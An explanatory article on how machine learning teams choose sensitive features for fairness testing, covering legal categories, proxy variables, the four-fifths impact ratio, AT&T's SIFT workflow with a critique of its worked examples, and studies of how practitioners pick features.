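# Choosing Sensitive Features for Fairness Testing in Machine Learning: Past Projects, Legal Review and Proxy Variables

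## What is a sensitive feature, and why name it before modelling?

Fairness testing in machine learning compares how a model treats different groups of people, so a team first has to choose which groups to compare. It might compare men with women, younger people with older ones, or native speakers of a language with everybody else. Each choice needs different data and can lead to a different verdict on the same model. The attributes a team decides to test against are its sensitive features, and the full set is its sensitive list.

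Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* describes a company that wants software to screen job applications (Fairlearn is an open-source Python library for measuring and reducing unfairness in models). The company has records on people it has already employed. Most columns contain what it knew when each person applied, such as years of experience, degree subject and previous employer. These are the features, $X$. One column contains the person's later job evaluation, which the company would like to predict for new applicants. This is the label, $Y$. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a rule for predicting $Y$ from $X$, and that rule is the model. Given a new applicant's features, the model returns a prediction, $\hat{Y}$. It usually does this by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold, and applicants above the threshold get an interview.

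We use a separate letter, $A$, for the sensitive feature. It may or may not be a column in $X$, and the company may not hold it at all.

### Sensitive, protected and special category

Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines sensitive features as those that identify the groups at risk of harm from a system. Whether somebody is a native speaker of a language can be a sensitive feature, although it may raise no privacy concern. "Protected attribute" is used for roughly the same thing in much of the research literature, but Fairlearn avoids the term because it comes from anti-discrimination law and the library is meant for a wider range of settings. Caton and Haas (2020), in their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, go further and allow any feature of the data that concerns people. They also observe that relatively few researchers have tried to determine whether variables outside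 the existing legal lists, or rare combinations of variables, deserve protection.

The term "protected characteristic" is narrower, covering only attributes on which a particular law forbids discrimination in a particular setting. *Equality Act 2010* (2026), a draft code of practice that the UK government presented to Parliament in May, sets out the Equality Act's nine: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership.

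The term "special category data" comes from a different body of law, data protection law, which governs what an organisation may do with personal information and puts extra restrictions on some kinds. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits organisations from processing these kinds unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. They are genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, data on someone's health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or trade union membership. Sex and age are not on the list. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* gives the same list.

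So the three ideas overlap without coinciding, as a few attributes show.

| Attribute | Among the nine UK protected characteristics? | Special category data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Criminal convictions | No | No, but separate rules apply |
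| Household income | No | No |

A team could list any of these features as sensitive. *What is special category data*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that the special categories exclude convictions and also financial data, even though people may well regard financial data as sensitive. *How do the protected characteristics of the Equality Act compare*, Loughborough University's guide for its researchers, explains that using someone's age requires a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, while using someone's disability also requires a condition from Article 9. A team that takes "sensitive" to mean "special category" will therefore leave out sex and age, two of the most common grounds for complaint in hiring. If it takes "sensitive" to mean "protected", it will leave out income, although *Enabling responsible access to demographic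 data to make AI systems fairer* (2023), a UK government report, includes socioeconomic attributes in the data that many methods of detecting bias require.

### Input, test variable, constraint

Arguments about whether a company "may use" sex or race often run together three quite different uses.

The feature can be a model input, a column of $X$ that affects each prediction directly, as it would in a hiring model that added points for being male. Most people who object to using sensitive features have this use in mind. Their objection is usually sound in hiring, but it does not hold everywhere. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, point out that medication sometimes depends on race in legitimate ways because race correlates with underlying causes, so forcing prescriptions to be uncorrelated with race could hurt patients. Mougan and colleagues (2023), in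 *Fairness implications of encoding protected categorical attributes*, note that in earlier research, explicitly using protected attributes improved both the performance and the fairness of some models.

The feature can be used for testing while staying outside the model. The team adds the column $A$ to the finished predictions and compares selection rates or error rates between groups, without changing any applicant's score.

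Or the feature can be part of a constraint in training. An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the rule with the smallest average error. A constrained one looks for the rule with the smallest average error among those that also satisfy a condition on groups, for example

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) \;\ge\; P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all groups } a, b.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no group's selection rate may fall more than five percentage points below another's. The algorithm needs $A$ for the people in the training records, but the finished model can run on $X$ alone, so the company need not ask new applicants for $A$. Another popular repair sets a different score threshold for each group after training. Unlike a training constraint, it requires the sensitive feature at the moment of decision, which raises the same legal problem as using the feature as an input.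 Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, point out that UK law forbids changing an outcome on the basis of such an attribute except in special cases.

A company can therefore have good reasons to keep sex out of the model's inputs and still need it for testing. Waller and colleagues report that many organisations collect no sensitive attributes because they worry, sometimes mistakenly, that they may not lawfully use them to audit their own systems. Yet most methods for reducing bias require the team to identify the sensitive attributes first.

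### Why deleting the column is not enough

The usual alternative is to remove the sensitive column and do nothing more. MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and describe it as the default in machine learning. Part of its appeal is that two applicants whose remaining records match will get the same score. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course book, describes inspecting the feature list as the easiest fairness check to do and the hardest to defend.

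But other columns carry the same information. Suppose a model uses only postcode and selects 40% of applicants from the north of a city and 20% from the south. If 70% of one ethnic group lives in the north and 30% of another, the model will select 34% of the first group and 26% of the second, even though it has no column for ethnicity. A variable that stands in for a sensitive feature is called a proxy variable. Postcodes are the standard example in the United States, where they correlate strongly with race. Caton and Haas list others from the literature: occupation, working hours and university faculty for gender, and personality test data for disability.

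Many weak proxies can together reveal a sensitive feature. Barocas and colleagues use the example of browsing history, in which a visit to one website is only slightly more common among women than among men, but hundreds of such differences add up. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of $n$ independent, normally distributed features. The best possible guess at a person's group is then right with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 54% for one feature, 84% for 100 and 98% for 400. Real features are rarely independent, so real accuracy rises more slowly, but hundreds of inputs often contain most of the information needed to reconstruct the deleted column. If sex helped to predict the label before the deletion, the algorithm will tend to learn nearly the same rule from the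 remaining columns.

A short, hand-picked list of features may contain no good proxy, as Barocas and colleagues grant, but the label can still be biased. If biased managers gave women worse evaluations for the same work, a model that predicts those evaluations accurately will reproduce the managers' bias wherever the features make that possible. Something similar happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1980s. Staff first screened applicants with a computer program, which its designer had modelled closely on the choices staff were already making. As Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) recount in *Reranking Individuals*, the program unfairly rejected women and people whose names did not sound European.

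If the company removes sex from the entire dataset, and not just from the model's inputs, it can no longer check how the model affects women.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes two ways a hiring process can discriminate. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. An employer does this by marking applicants down for being women, or by marking down graduates of women's colleges in order to disadvantage women.

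Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. For example, a job requirement to lift 100 pounds may exclude more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it (*DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*, a 2026 note from the law firm Parsons Behle).

The most common measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by a comparison group's rate. In hiring, the favourable outcome is selection, and the comparison group is normally the one with the highest selection rate. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have equal rates.

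The best-known benchmark for the ratio is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for deciding which procedures to examine more closely, so Waller and colleagues overstate it when they write that US law defines a system as unfair below that line. A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance. An employer whose procedure does have an adverse impact can defend it by validating the procedure with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The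 rule's official standing is now in dispute, since the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the guidelines unconstitutional in June.

Now suppose the company's model selects 285 of 1,000 applicants, and the team computes the ratio for sex and for age.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 135 | 27% | 0.90 |
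| Under 40 | 600 | 216 | 36% | 1.00 |
| 40 or over | 400 | 69 | 17.25% | 0.48 |

Both comparisons use the same people and the same 285 decisions. With only sex on the list, the model passes comfortably. The ratio is 0.90, and the gap of three percentage points is about one standard error, well within chance. With age on the list, the model fails badly. Older applicants get through at less than half the rate of younger ones, a gap of more than six standard errors. The age gap might still have a lawful explanation, but nobody will look for one if the gap hasn't been calculated.

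A team that copied its list of sensitive features from the Uniform Guidelines, the document that contains the four-fifths rule, would never calculate the 0.48. The Guidelines call for employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, and do not apply to employers' duties under the federal laws on age and disability discrimination. Age discrimination in employment is still unlawful in the United States, under a separate statute that protects people from the age of 40.

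### What depends on the list

If a team chooses its sensitive features after training the model, it may be too late to get the data. If the application forms had no question about disability, the dataset will have no disability column, and where the attribute is special category data, the company needs a legal basis before it collects anything. Choosing late also makes it tempting to list only the features on which the model passes. Someone who has seen both halves of the table above can include sex, leave out age, and report a pass.

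How the data is recorded matters as much as whether it is recorded. If the team has each applicant's age in years, it can split applicants at 40, or at 50 or 60 if problems seem more likely there. It could not have produced the table from records that only grouped applicants as "under 60" or "60 and over". Barocas and colleagues warn that categories that are too coarse, too fine or simply wrong can themselves cause harm.

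Naming a sensitive feature early gives a team time to gather enough data to test it. Suppose only 10 of the applicants are disabled and the model selects two of them, against 30% of everybody else. The impact ratio is 0.67, which looks like a failure, but selecting one more disabled applicant would have raised it to 1.00. A ratio that changes this much with one decision is unreliable, so the guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A team that knows from the start that it will test for disability can plan to pool several hiring rounds or seek out more records. This planning also affects the model itself, because a company that has hired few women has few women's records to train it on, which may make its predictions for women less accurate. If the team wants to examine combinations of features, each added feature divides the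 data further. Two sexes, two age bands and the five racial and ethnic groups in the guidelines make 20 groups, or an average of 50 people in each out of 1,000.

The list also determines which tests the team can run. The team can calculate an impact ratio from just the decisions and the group column. To compare error rates, such as the share of good candidates the model turns down in each group, the team also needs to know who the good candidates were, which limits the calculation to a smaller set of people. The two kinds of test can give different results. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the people hired from the second group will perform worse, leaving a bad track record for the next model to learn from.

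## How can a workflow organise the choice?

A large company may run hundreds of machine learning projects, each of which needs a list of sensitive features. Without a workflow, each team starts its list from scratch, even if colleagues have already worked out which features matter for the same kind of customer. A workflow can specify when a team must choose its features and whom it must ask, and store the decision where the next team will find it.

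The most complete published design is SIFT, proposed at AT&T Labs in *System to Integrate Fairness Transparently* (Dodwell, Flynn and colleagues, 2020). The idea comes from computer security. Antivirus programs check files against a shared, growing library of known attacks, and SIFT is meant to give a company a similar library of the bias problems found in its own projects.

SIFT has four stages, called pipelines. In information gathering, the team chooses its sensitive features and decides whether the project needs fairness checks. In the pre-model pipeline, the team checks the data, and in the model-involved pipeline, it trains and tests a model and tries to repair any bias. A team whose model is already in use skips these two and goes to the outcome-involved pipeline, which tests the model's decisions. Each function in the published pseudo-code has a prefix showing whether software can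 run it (M) or a person has to take part (H).

### From a project description to a sensitive list

The team opens a project record with a name, a description of the project's background and aim, and the location of its data. SIFT then compares the description with those of every other project in the company's database. It strips out punctuation and common words such as "the", reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and gives a weight to each word and two-word phrase. In the usual version of this method, known as TF-IDF, the weight of term $t$ in description $d$ is

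$$w_{t,d} = f_{t,d}\,\log\frac{N}{n_t},$$

where $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times the term appears in the description, $N$ is the number of projects and $n_t$ is the number of descriptions that contain the term. "Customer" probably appears in most of a telecoms company's descriptions, so it gets a low weight. "Early adopter" is rarer and gets a higher one. The similarity of two descriptions $d$ and $e$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

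$$\text{sim}(d,e) = \frac{\sum_t w_{t,d}\,w_{t,e}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,d}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,e}^2}}.$$

The similarity score is 0 if two descriptions share no terms and 1 if their term weights are in the same proportions. If each description has eight equally weighted terms and they share four, the score is 0.5. SIFT returns every project that scores above a set threshold.

A person then reviews the matches and keeps the relevant ones. This removes false matches but can't recover missed ones. If one team wrote "predict churn" and another wrote "find customers about to leave", the score may fall below the threshold, and the reviewer won't see the earlier project.

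Next the team chooses its sensitive features, based on the features used in the matched projects, legal constraints and its own knowledge of the field. If there are no matches, it relies on the law and its own knowledge. Dodwell and colleagues write out the search line by line in pseudo-code, but for the choice itself they give only a function name, `H_identifySensitiveCategories`, and a sentence or two of explanation. They leave the decision to the team, with no rule for what to do when two earlier projects used different lists or when a lawyer suggests a feature that no project has tested.

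Information gathering ends with a risk assessment, which covers business, contractual and legal constraints and the likely effect on customers. The team can then continue, stop because the risk of bias is too high, or leave SIFT because it sees no fairness concern. Dodwell and colleagues want teams to be able to leave quickly when a project does not affect customers or its data contains no demographic or geographic proxies. But the software does not look for proxies until the next pipeline, so a team that leaves because it believes it has none will miss the check that could find them.

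### Checks on the data

The pre-model pipeline first checks for sparse groups, which have too few records for a model to learn from. If it finds one, the team can collect more data or continue and let a later step give the existing records more weight.

The next step is to look for proxy variables by testing each sensitive feature against each of the other features, one pair at a time. The team can then drop any proxies. Dodwell and colleagues acknowledge that this check misses combinations of features that together reveal a sensitive feature, which is one reason they test again after training.

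Finally, the team checks the label for bias, which the model would probably reproduce. The team then assesses the risks again, because these results can change the case for the project. If the most useful predictor is a proxy for race, for instance, the team may prefer not to build the model.

### What a bias history contains

SIFT stores the results of these checks in a bias history, adding an entry at each step. Dodwell and colleagues give the history seven fields. The right-hand column below shows how a team might fill them in for the marketing project described later.

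| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `step` | Position in the sequence of tasks | 5 |
| `sift_pipeline` | Current pipeline | Model-involved |
| `bias_features` | Sensitive features under consideration | Marital status, race, sex |
| `bias_detection_function` | Test used | Impact ratio |
| `bias_mitigation_function` | Repair tried | Adversarial debiasing |
| `mitigation_success_status` | Whether the test still found bias after the repair | True (no bias found) |
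| `details` | Results, actions and anything else | Ratio for sex rose from 0.79 to 0.88 |

A later team can see from this record which features its predecessors tested, how they tested them and whether the repair worked. Dodwell and colleagues point out that companies do not usually track whether repairs work. They also hope that a company could use the record to defend its decisions against challenges.

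There is no field for the reasons behind the sensitive list, or for features the team considered and rejected. Unless somebody writes these under `details`, a later reader who sees marital status, race and sex listed cannot tell whether the team left out age on legal advice or never thought of it.

The database includes abandoned projects as well as finished ones, which is useful because a team may have abandoned a project after finding bias in it. However, it deletes abandoned projects after a period the company sets.

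### Human Oversight Guides

Several steps in SIFT need knowledge that data scientists tend not to have. Dodwell and colleagues list some of the decisions involved: which repair to choose, how much extra data to collect for it, what the repair will cost, and whether to redesign the project so that it needs less auditing.

In a revised version of the paper from 2021, Dodwell and colleagues add Human Oversight Guides to help with such decisions. Experts from a company's legal, privacy, compliance, HR and communications departments answer a set of standard questions in advance, and the paper supplies 14 questions to start from. A project team can then look up the answer to a routine question without arranging a meeting, and two teams that ask the same question will get the same answer. However, the experts write their answers without having seen the project. Someone also has to revise the guides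 when the law changes, or teams will keep following outdated advice.

### Two marketing projects

Dodwell and colleagues illustrate the workflow with a company launching a new service that wants to offer exclusive discounts to existing customers who are likely to be early adopters. The company surveys a small sample of customers about whether they would take up the service and uses their answers as the label. For the features, it buys marketing data on all its customers, including demographic details and consumer segments based on social media, browsing and purchases.

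Team A opens a record, searches the database and talks to experts in the business units that ran similar projects. It chooses marital status, race and sex as its sensitive features, because the company does not want the discounts to go disproportionately to any group defined by them. After the team consults legal and compliance staff, the risk assessment shows that the project should go through the rest of SIFT. The company's standard procedure for marketing projects is to calculate impact ratios and accept values between 0.8 and 1.2.

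The project stops at the check for sparse groups. The company requires each group to make up at least 10% of the records, and only 5% of Team A's records belong to non-white customers. The team decides to collect more data and closes the project. The project's record goes into the database, which will delete it after a year.

Six months later, Team B starts again with data from a new survey. It searches for earlier work, finds Team A's record, and copies the sensitive list and the choice of procedure. If Team B had started another seven months later, the record would no longer have been available. This time there are no sparse groups. The proxy check finds nothing, and the impact ratios of the survey answers are all within the accepted range. Team B trains a logistic regression, a simple and widely used model, on half of the survey records and tests it on the other half.

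| Impact ratio in | Sex | Race | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| First model | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Repaired model | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The model has widened the gap between the sexes that was already in the survey answers, and the ratio of 0.79 is just outside the range. Team B repairs the model with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model predicts each customer's sex from the first model's predictions, and training penalises the first model when the second is accurate. The ratio for sex rises to 0.88, while accuracy falls from 77.6% to 76.2%, which means about 320 more mistakes in about 22,600 test records. Legal and compliance staff read the bias history and agree that the team has dealt with the bias, and the company schedules the model for deployment.

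With the accepted range, the result can depend on which group's rate the team divides by the other. Marital status passes in the first model with a ratio of 0.82, but if the team had divided the same two rates the other way round, the ratio would have been 1.22 and the feature would have failed. A range of 0.8 to 1.25 would give the same result either way.

Readers also learn little from the example about how to choose sensitive features. Dodwell and colleagues do not describe the earlier projects that Team A found, or explain how these led the team to choose marital status, race and sex. They give no reason for leaving out age, although the model uses it as an input. Team B then copies the list, and whether the two projects are similar enough to justify this is a separate question.

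### How the example's data was made

Both surveys are fictional. The demographic details come from the Adult dataset, a public collection of US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. Dodwell and colleagues removed incomplete records, which left 45,222. Team B gets all of them, and Team A gets a small subsample that Dodwell and colleagues selected to be only 5% non-white, so that Team A would have a shortage to find.

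They reduced race to "white" and "non-white" and marital status to "married" and "single". In their hiring example, built on the same dataset, 14% of the people are non-white, enough to pass a 10% minimum. If Team B had kept the dataset's separate racial categories, at most one non-white group could have reached 10%, so the check might have stopped Team B as well.

The consumer segments are 50 simulated yes-or-no features. For 45 of them, Dodwell and colleagues drew a probability at random between 0.2 and 0.8 and applied it to everyone, so these features have nothing to do with sex, race or marital status. They made the other five depend on sex and marital status. The probability that a customer has one of these five is

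$$p = \frac{e^{-1+m+s}}{1+e^{-1+m+s}},$$

where $m$ is 1 for married people and 0 for single people, and $s$ is 1 for men and 0 for women. That comes to 27% for single women, 50% for single men and married women, and 73% for married men.

They then simulated the label from income, these five features and ten of the unrelated ones, with randomly chosen coefficients and added noise. Neither the formula for the label nor the model's inputs include sex, race or marital status.

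This is hard to reconcile with the finding of no proxies. Five of the features are proxies for sex and marital status by design. Team B used a chi-squared test, which measures whether two features vary together more than chance would explain. It counted a feature as a proxy if the p-value was below 0.01 divided by the number of features tested. With about fifty features, this requires a test statistic of roughly 14. The five features differ by 23 percentage points between men and women of the same marital status, and the overall gap is wider because men in the dataset are more often married. Across 45,222 people, a gap of 23 points produces a statistic of over 2,000.

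The ratio of 0.79 suggests the same thing, because a model that has no column for sex can select men and women at such different rates only if some of its inputs differ between the sexes. Dodwell and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. It may be a reporting error, or the code they ran may have differed from the procedure they described. Either way, the example is not evidence that the proxy check works. The later test of the model's decisions detected the gap, which supports their advice to test again after training.

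### The hiring example

Dodwell and colleagues' hiring example follows the outcome-involved pipeline. A company uses an existing model to pick 500 candidates for interview. The team finds a project for a past position that used race, sex and country of origin as its sensitive features. After talking to that project's team and to HR, the new team keeps the same list.

In SIFT, the team then checks whether the make-up of the applicants has changed since the older project. Dodwell and colleagues suppose that only the racial make-up has changed, so the team tests only race. Non-white people make up 14% of the applicants but 6.8% of the shortlist (34 of 500 people). The team re-ranks the candidates until non-white people also make up 14% of the shortlist (70 people).

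Sex and country of origin are still on the list, but nobody tests them in the new shortlist because the older project is thought to have dealt with them already. However, women's share of the shortlist can fall even if their share of applicants stays the same, for instance because the new job calls for different qualifications. Testing both features would have meant calculating only two more ratios, which takes almost no work.

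### What has happened since 2020

Dodwell and colleagues propose SIFT and demonstrate it on public and simulated data, but they report no trial in a working company. They argue that reusing earlier work saves money, and that the savings increase as the database grows, but they do not measure any savings. They acknowledge that the first projects will cost more because there will be little to reuse, and that SIFT depends on project managers keeping good records. SIFT also does not cover models that keep learning from new data after deployment.

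No account of a later implementation or evaluation of SIFT seems to be public. The OECD's *System to Integrate Fairness Transparently (SIFT)*, an entry in its online catalogue of AI tools, invites users to submit use cases but lists none. AT&T applied for a patent on a related idea in December 2019, though the patent does not show that anybody used the system. *Bias scoring of machine learning project data* (Dodwell, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes software that groups a proposed project with others that have similar bias characteristics, estimates its risk of bias and recommends a remedy. The software could use machine learning for both the grouping and the risk score, whereas in SIFT a person checks the matches and assesses the risk.

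In January 2025, IEEE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards, issued a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024 (IEEE, 2025). It centres on a running record that IEEE calls a "Bias Profile". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), this record tracks decisions about identifying bias, assessing risk and reducing bias throughout a system's life. It resembles SIFT's bias history, although there is no sign that one derives from the other.

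Many teams could use such a record. In interviews for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), people who build recommender systems at big technology companies said that they reused fairness metrics from earlier projects, when available, in their first prototypes. By the end of the collaboration stage, they had typically developed about five new ones. According to the study, this ad hoc approach makes it harder to build up knowledge within a company and leads to different systems meeting different standards.

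### Choices that a workflow leaves open

*Fair Enough?*, by Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, lists eight questions rather than setting out a procedure. The team thinks developers cannot settle these questions by technical means. Four of them concern the choice of sensitive features. Data scientists at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo wrote the paper with a colleague from a university in Pisa, and the views are their own, not the bank's.

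The first question is which groups deserve protection in a given case. Each of the EU's anti-discrimination directives covers particular characteristics in particular settings, so a developer working in another setting has no clear list of protected characteristics to use. In SIFT, a team consults the law and earlier projects, which helps only if these contain an answer.

They also ask whether developers should collect sensitive data solely to test for discrimination. In a longer version of the paper, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) imagine a team that has built a system for ranking job applicants and has taken care over gender and nationality. The team's boss points out that the team does not know how the system treats people of different religions or political opinions, because the application form did not cover either. SIFT's checks need a column for each sensitive feature, so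 they would not help this team.

Testers also have to decide how to divide people into groups. Regoli and colleagues give the example of a model that treats people under 30 and people over 60 equally overall, but treats those aged 20 to 25 very differently from those aged 60 to 65. Dodwell and colleagues merge all non-white people into one group without comment.

The last of the four questions is which combinations of features to test, because nobody can test them all. SIFT's functions take one sensitive feature at a time.

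The other half of the list deals with what counts as unfair discrimination, including which business reasons can justify a gap between groups. For delicate areas such as recruitment, Regoli and colleagues suggest that people agree in advance on the only attributes a model may use, rather than listing those it may not, and accept whatever gaps between groups result. A team would then not have to search for proxies among hundreds of columns. But somebody would still have to decide which gaps are acceptable, which is hard to do without first measuring them for particular groups.

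### Starting from the law, or from the process

*A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a process that relies less on a company's past. The team first identifies which columns in its training data are legally protected attributes, and may add others that people cannot control, such as health. It then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns using Kendall's tau, which compares rankings. If a feature's correlation with a protected attribute is above about 0.5, the team uses the feature with caution or treats it as protected too. The list of sensitive features can therefore grow as the team examines its data, whereas a team using SIFT would consider dropping a proxy. The team chooses its fairness measure before it builds the model, and an oversight committee with experts in both hiring and machine learning reviews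 the results.

This approach suits a company with no earlier projects to search. But it starts from the columns the company already has, so a team with no disability column would have nothing to list for disability.

*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, adapted from safety engineering, that starts with an organisation's process rather than a list of attributes. People who know the process first map its steps, decisions and participants with help from fairness experts. They then identify where somebody could be treated unfairly and rate each hazard by its likelihood and potential harm. The harm ratings run from none, for a difference in treatment that is intentional and justified, to critical, for unfairness built into the structure of the process. Finally, they look for changes that would reduce the hazard, such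 as having a second person review a decision independently. This can uncover problems that no test of a model would reveal, such as an interviewer with vague criteria or candidates who do not all receive the same information.

Unlike SIFT, this method has been tried in real organisations. Broccia and colleagues applied it to recruitment at an international machinery and automation company and at a public higher-education institution, and found hazards in up to 27% of the process elements. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the proposed changes appropriate, but warned that local circumstances might make some changes hard to carry out. The evidence is participants' opinions, and the study did not measure whether the changes made recruitment fairer.

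## How do practitioners choose in practice?

Without prompting, experienced data scientists often build a model without choosing any sensitive features. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed 12 data scientists, each with at least five years' experience, and deliberately did not mention fairness when recruiting them. Participants worked in online notebooks, which are documents where people write and run code in short blocks. They had about an hour for each of two tasks. In one, they predicted which bank loans were risky, using the German Credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 loan applicants' records. In the other, they predicted people's incomes from the Adult census data so that a state government could decide who should get housing aid.

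In the first session, the 12 participants had no guidance on fairness. All of them checked their model's overall performance, but none checked whether it treated groups differently. Only two looked at how the data was distributed across subgroups. At least a day later, they did the other task with some help. Half had a short story about bias at the top of the notebook, and the other half used Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing models.

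| Session | Explored subgroups in the data | Audited the model for bias |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Short story | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Aequitas | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The participants had the skill to check for bias, since most of them did so once something reminded them. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the session without guidance always came first. The sample was also only 12 people. Even if they had been a random sample of data scientists, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

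The study is also weak evidence of which features people would choose for themselves. In the loan task, the story named race, gender and sexual orientation as grounds for bias in lending and quoted a statistic about women. A participant who then compared men with women may have done so only because the story suggested it.

### Sex first, then personal experience

The closest look at which features practitioners pick is *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners from fields including finance, retail, legal technology and the public sector, all of whom had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit.

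Each participant received about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools, with pupils' grades and details of their families and schooling. The task was to build a model to help teachers decide which pupils needed extra tutoring. Deng and colleagues chose a less well-known dataset to see how people would think through unfamiliar data. After 30 to 60 minutes of preparation, participants spent an hour explaining their choices aloud while trying out two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

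Nine of the 11 practitioners assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. "The first thing is, of course, check the sex," one of them said. Other suggestions varied with the practitioner. A former teacher picked the columns for the mother's and father's jobs, saying that knowing how educated a pupil's parents are can bias teachers. A data scientist in Sweden said that datasets there rarely include race, and wanted to ask domain experts which features might introduce bias.

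By Deng and colleagues' count, seven of the nine practitioners then tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring the sensitive features, though the participant codes in the paper match for only six. None of the seven considered whether the remaining columns might contain proxies. This is fairness through unawareness again, and it suggests that these practitioners understood a list of sensitive features as a list of columns to delete.

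Many participants knew they lacked expertise, and several wanted to talk to education specialists, lawyers or the people who had collected the data. But when they started writing code, most copied examples from the toolkits' tutorials, and only one tried to think through what the choice of sensitive features or fairness metrics might imply. A project may therefore end up with a tutorial's sensitive features only because they were already in the copied code.

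### What toolkits add

A fairness toolkit calculates differences between groups, but the user normally has to specify the groups. IBM advises using AI Fairness 360 only for certain problems with well-defined protected attributes.

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) looked at how toolkits affect people's thinking. Between April and June 2022, they interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom already had experience with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. All 30 did a task on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten without this experience then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, on predicting how much patients would use medical services.

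Before the tutorial, these ten participants did not naturally bring up fairness. Afterwards they talked about unfair outputs, compared fairness metrics and suggested ways to reduce the problems. So either the toolkits or the tutorial made them more aware of fairness.

However, 12 of the 30 practitioners used the toolkits uncritically. They calculated every available metric without asking what it meant, or accepted a model once certain numbers looked good. This was most common among people new to fairness (6 of 10) and least common among the most experienced (2 of 11). One participant complained that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". A team that works this way can calculate many metrics for sex without considering whether sex is the right feature to test.

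Some of the confusion was over terms such as "bias", "sensitive feature" and "protected attribute", and it led to flawed practices. Several newcomers understood bias purely as a statistical skew, and one gave the example of noise from a particular machine for measuring blood pressure. Someone who understands the word this way will look for faulty equipment, which is worth finding, but not for groups of people the model might treat unfairly. Another participant realized that protecting a few variables does not remove bias, but only after the interviewer brought up proxies.

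Three practitioners with long experience in machine learning but no training in fairness also evaluated their models on subgroups. People who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines tended to be more critical than those who had learned about it from code. Balayn and colleagues point out that interviews like these cannot establish which factors caused the differences.

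### Warnings while people work

Software can look for sensitive features that practitioners forget to check for. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension called Retrograde that shows warnings in a notebook as a data scientist works. It uses column names, such as "gender", and sampled values, such as "M" and "F", to flag columns that may record a characteristic covered by US civil rights legislation. The user can correct its guesses. A second warning lists columns that correlate with the flagged ones, and the user decides what to do about them. In trial runs, participants who received both warnings at once felt overwhelmed, so the researchers delayed the second until people had finished exploring the data.

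They tested Retrograde on 51 data scientists from the US and UK, who had about two hours to build a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. The instructions did not mention fairness. Of three groups of 17, one saw warnings throughout, one saw them only near the end, and one saw none.

People who saw warnings throughout were far less likely to use characteristics such as race as model inputs than people who saw none. As a group, they also had smaller differences between races in their models' F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds. They were more sceptical of their own models and less comfortable deploying them. Participants who saw no warnings did not calculate the same information themselves, so they remained unaware of the problems.

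These results are good evidence that a timely warning changes what people do, but weaker evidence about how they choose sensitive features, because the software generated the list and the data scientists mostly had to react to it. Retrograde can also find sensitive features only among the columns already in a dataset.

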